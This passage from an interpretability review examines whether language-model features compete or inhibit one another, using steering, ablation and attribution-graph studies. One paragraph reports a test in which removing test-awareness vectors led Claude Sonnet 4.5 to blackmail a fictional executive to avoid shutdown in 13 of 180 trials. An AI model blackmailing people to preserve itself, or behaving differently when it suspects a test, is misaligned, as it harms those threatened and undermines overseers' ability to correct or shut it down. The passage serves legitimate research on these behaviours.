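When one of the tasks was arithmetic, however, the concept and the answer to the calculation shared tokens only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. Both still usually appeared somewhere in the sentence, though the answer appeared in 72% of trials, down from 95%. So two concepts can be present together without much competition, but a calculation tends to exclude other content from the tokens where its answer appears. This could be inhibition, or the model might just handle the two tasks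 at different tokens.

### Does the model choose between two readings?

If two concepts inhibit each other, a small initial advantage for one could grow until it excludes the other. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this winner-take-all effect by mixing the input vectors of two country names in ordinary sentences. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied the mixture from entirely one country to entirely the other.

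In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to the activations for one country, then switched abruptly to those for the other as the mixture changed. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle-layer activations for individual sentences were usually near those for one country or the other instead of halfway between.

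Mutual inhibition would produce this pattern, but so would a threshold that boosts whichever country is stronger. The main measure can't distinguish between them because it gives only the activation's position on a line between the two countries. Suppose the countries' directions are perpendicular and each has strength 4 when it appears alone. With both at strength 2, the activation is halfway along the line. It moves to three quarters of the way if one country rises to 4 and the other stays at 2, but also if one stays at 2 and the other falls to 0.

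Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discuss these results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. In their first draft, they wrote that the evidence showed limited capacity but not competitive, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. They proposed testing the model with ambiguous inputs and asking it to hold two concepts at once. After seeing the results of such tests, they concluded that the workspace has limited capacity, but that its limits may differ from those of people.

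They also think the estimate of 25 concepts is too high, because several words can describe one object or situation. They put more weight on the estimate of one or two ideas per layer and about six overall. Gurnee and colleagues report some competition for the workspace but don't claim that this competition works as it does in the brain.

### Using a concept to avoid saying it

In one of the workspace experiments, Gurnee and colleagues tested suppression with an intervention. They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 examples that the model normally answered correctly under both instructions.

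Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say the concept, whether it was supposed to name it or avoid it.

The early representation of France therefore helps the model avoid saying "France", while the late representation promotes the word. As a control, the researchers made an equally large change using another concept from the same category, which had a significantly smaller effect. This makes it less likely that the failures came merely from disturbing the model. The experiment measures a concept's effect on a word, so it doesn't identify which later features the early representation inhibits, if any.

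Another test used a fictional company where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. After the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it did so in 13. The share of trials in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the test therefore seems to make blackmail less likely, but the effect can pass through many sentences of written reasoning, so it isn't evidence that one feature directly inhibits another.

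### What can an attribution graph miss?

An attribution graph can miss inhibition because the transcoder only approximates the model. If an error node lowers a latent's score, researchers can see the contribution but not the feature responsible for it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. The known-entity circuit shows that inhibition can happen, but not how common it is.

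In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) show how much even a useful graph can leave out. They used a public cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B and automatically sorted latents into groups with names such as "Texas" and "capital". On the Dallas question, they put 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight groups, which accounted for only 53% of the influence from the input to the output. A graph with hand-chosen groups contained 21 latents and accounted for 30%.

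Fixed attention can also hide the most important part of a mechanism. In the example where Claude began to answer a harmful request, latents for the start of a new sentence seemed to help it refuse. When Lindsey and colleagues set these latents to zero but kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused without saying "However". When they let attention change, it kept answering the request. The latents helped trigger the refusal mainly by changing where the model attended, an effect the graph didn't include.

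### Which controls do intervention tests need?

Birardi and Paulo used stronger controls than the known-entity study. To change the model's answer from one state capital to another, they suppressed latents for the original state and its cities while raising those for the new state. They let attention change and tried different groups of latents and different strengths for each pair of states. The model gave the new capital for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs.

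They compared this with an equal number of random latents from the same layers. Only 0.7% of those swaps worked, even when they counted the best of three random sets and adjusted the strength for each. When they instead chose latents with the same total influence on the graph, regardless of meaning, 4.2% worked. The named groups also did better than both controls on questions about books, products and paintings.

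These controls show that the meaning of the latents matters, but the swaps don't establish whether one concept inhibits the other. Each swap suppresses the old concept and raises the new one at the same time, so the answer could change even if neither concept affects the other. Raising only the new concept and measuring the old concept's latents would test whether the new one inhibits the old.

Random controls can also be too weak. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the circuits (sets of attention heads and MLPs) responsible for six tasks in several language models. For most tasks, removing the circuit harmed performance more than removing a random set of components of the same size. But with one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Many of the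 components were important across tasks. A test of inhibition should therefore also use controls that matter to the model but are unrelated to the latent being measured.

The components found for a task also depend on the method used to find them. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for different tasks shared 56%. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more between examples. Their results for latents are only preliminary, but they don't suggest that circuits of latents are both specific to their tasks and consistent between examples.

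### When does steering stop being a fair test?

Lindsey and colleagues often inhibit a latent by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activation. If it was at 3, for example, they might set it to −3 or −6 instead of 0. Transcoder activations can't normally be negative, so this goes beyond removing the latent and pushes the model in the opposite direction. A large effect shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not how much the latent influences it on ordinary prompts.

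*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) measures the effects of steering at high strengths. On Qwen3-1.7B, one intervention made the activation vectors about 1.5 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees. Random directions that caused the same distortion reduced the variety of words in the model's answers by about a third, so they are useful for comparison but not harmless.

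A latent's effect can reverse as the steering strength changes. One latent was most active when Qwen explained that it was only an AI. The model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its normal answers to questions about its identity. Adding the latent's direction at higher strengths eventually reduced this rate to zero. At an intermediate strength, the model often wrote like a philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Someone who tested only a high strength could conclude that the latent suppresses disclaimers.

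Removing latents one at a time can hide inhibition by a group, just as removing virtual weights one at a time can. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents that they could suppress individually without affecting answers to practical questions, such as how to make tomato soup. Suppressing all three together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions with the same distortion.

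Raising or lowering a whole group of latents, as Lindsey and colleagues did, avoids that problem but doesn't identify which latents are responsible. Researchers can learn more by testing latents both separately and together, starting with changes within their normal range. If a later latent responds only when the change is several times larger than anything the model produces on its own, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the two latents compete in ordinary use.
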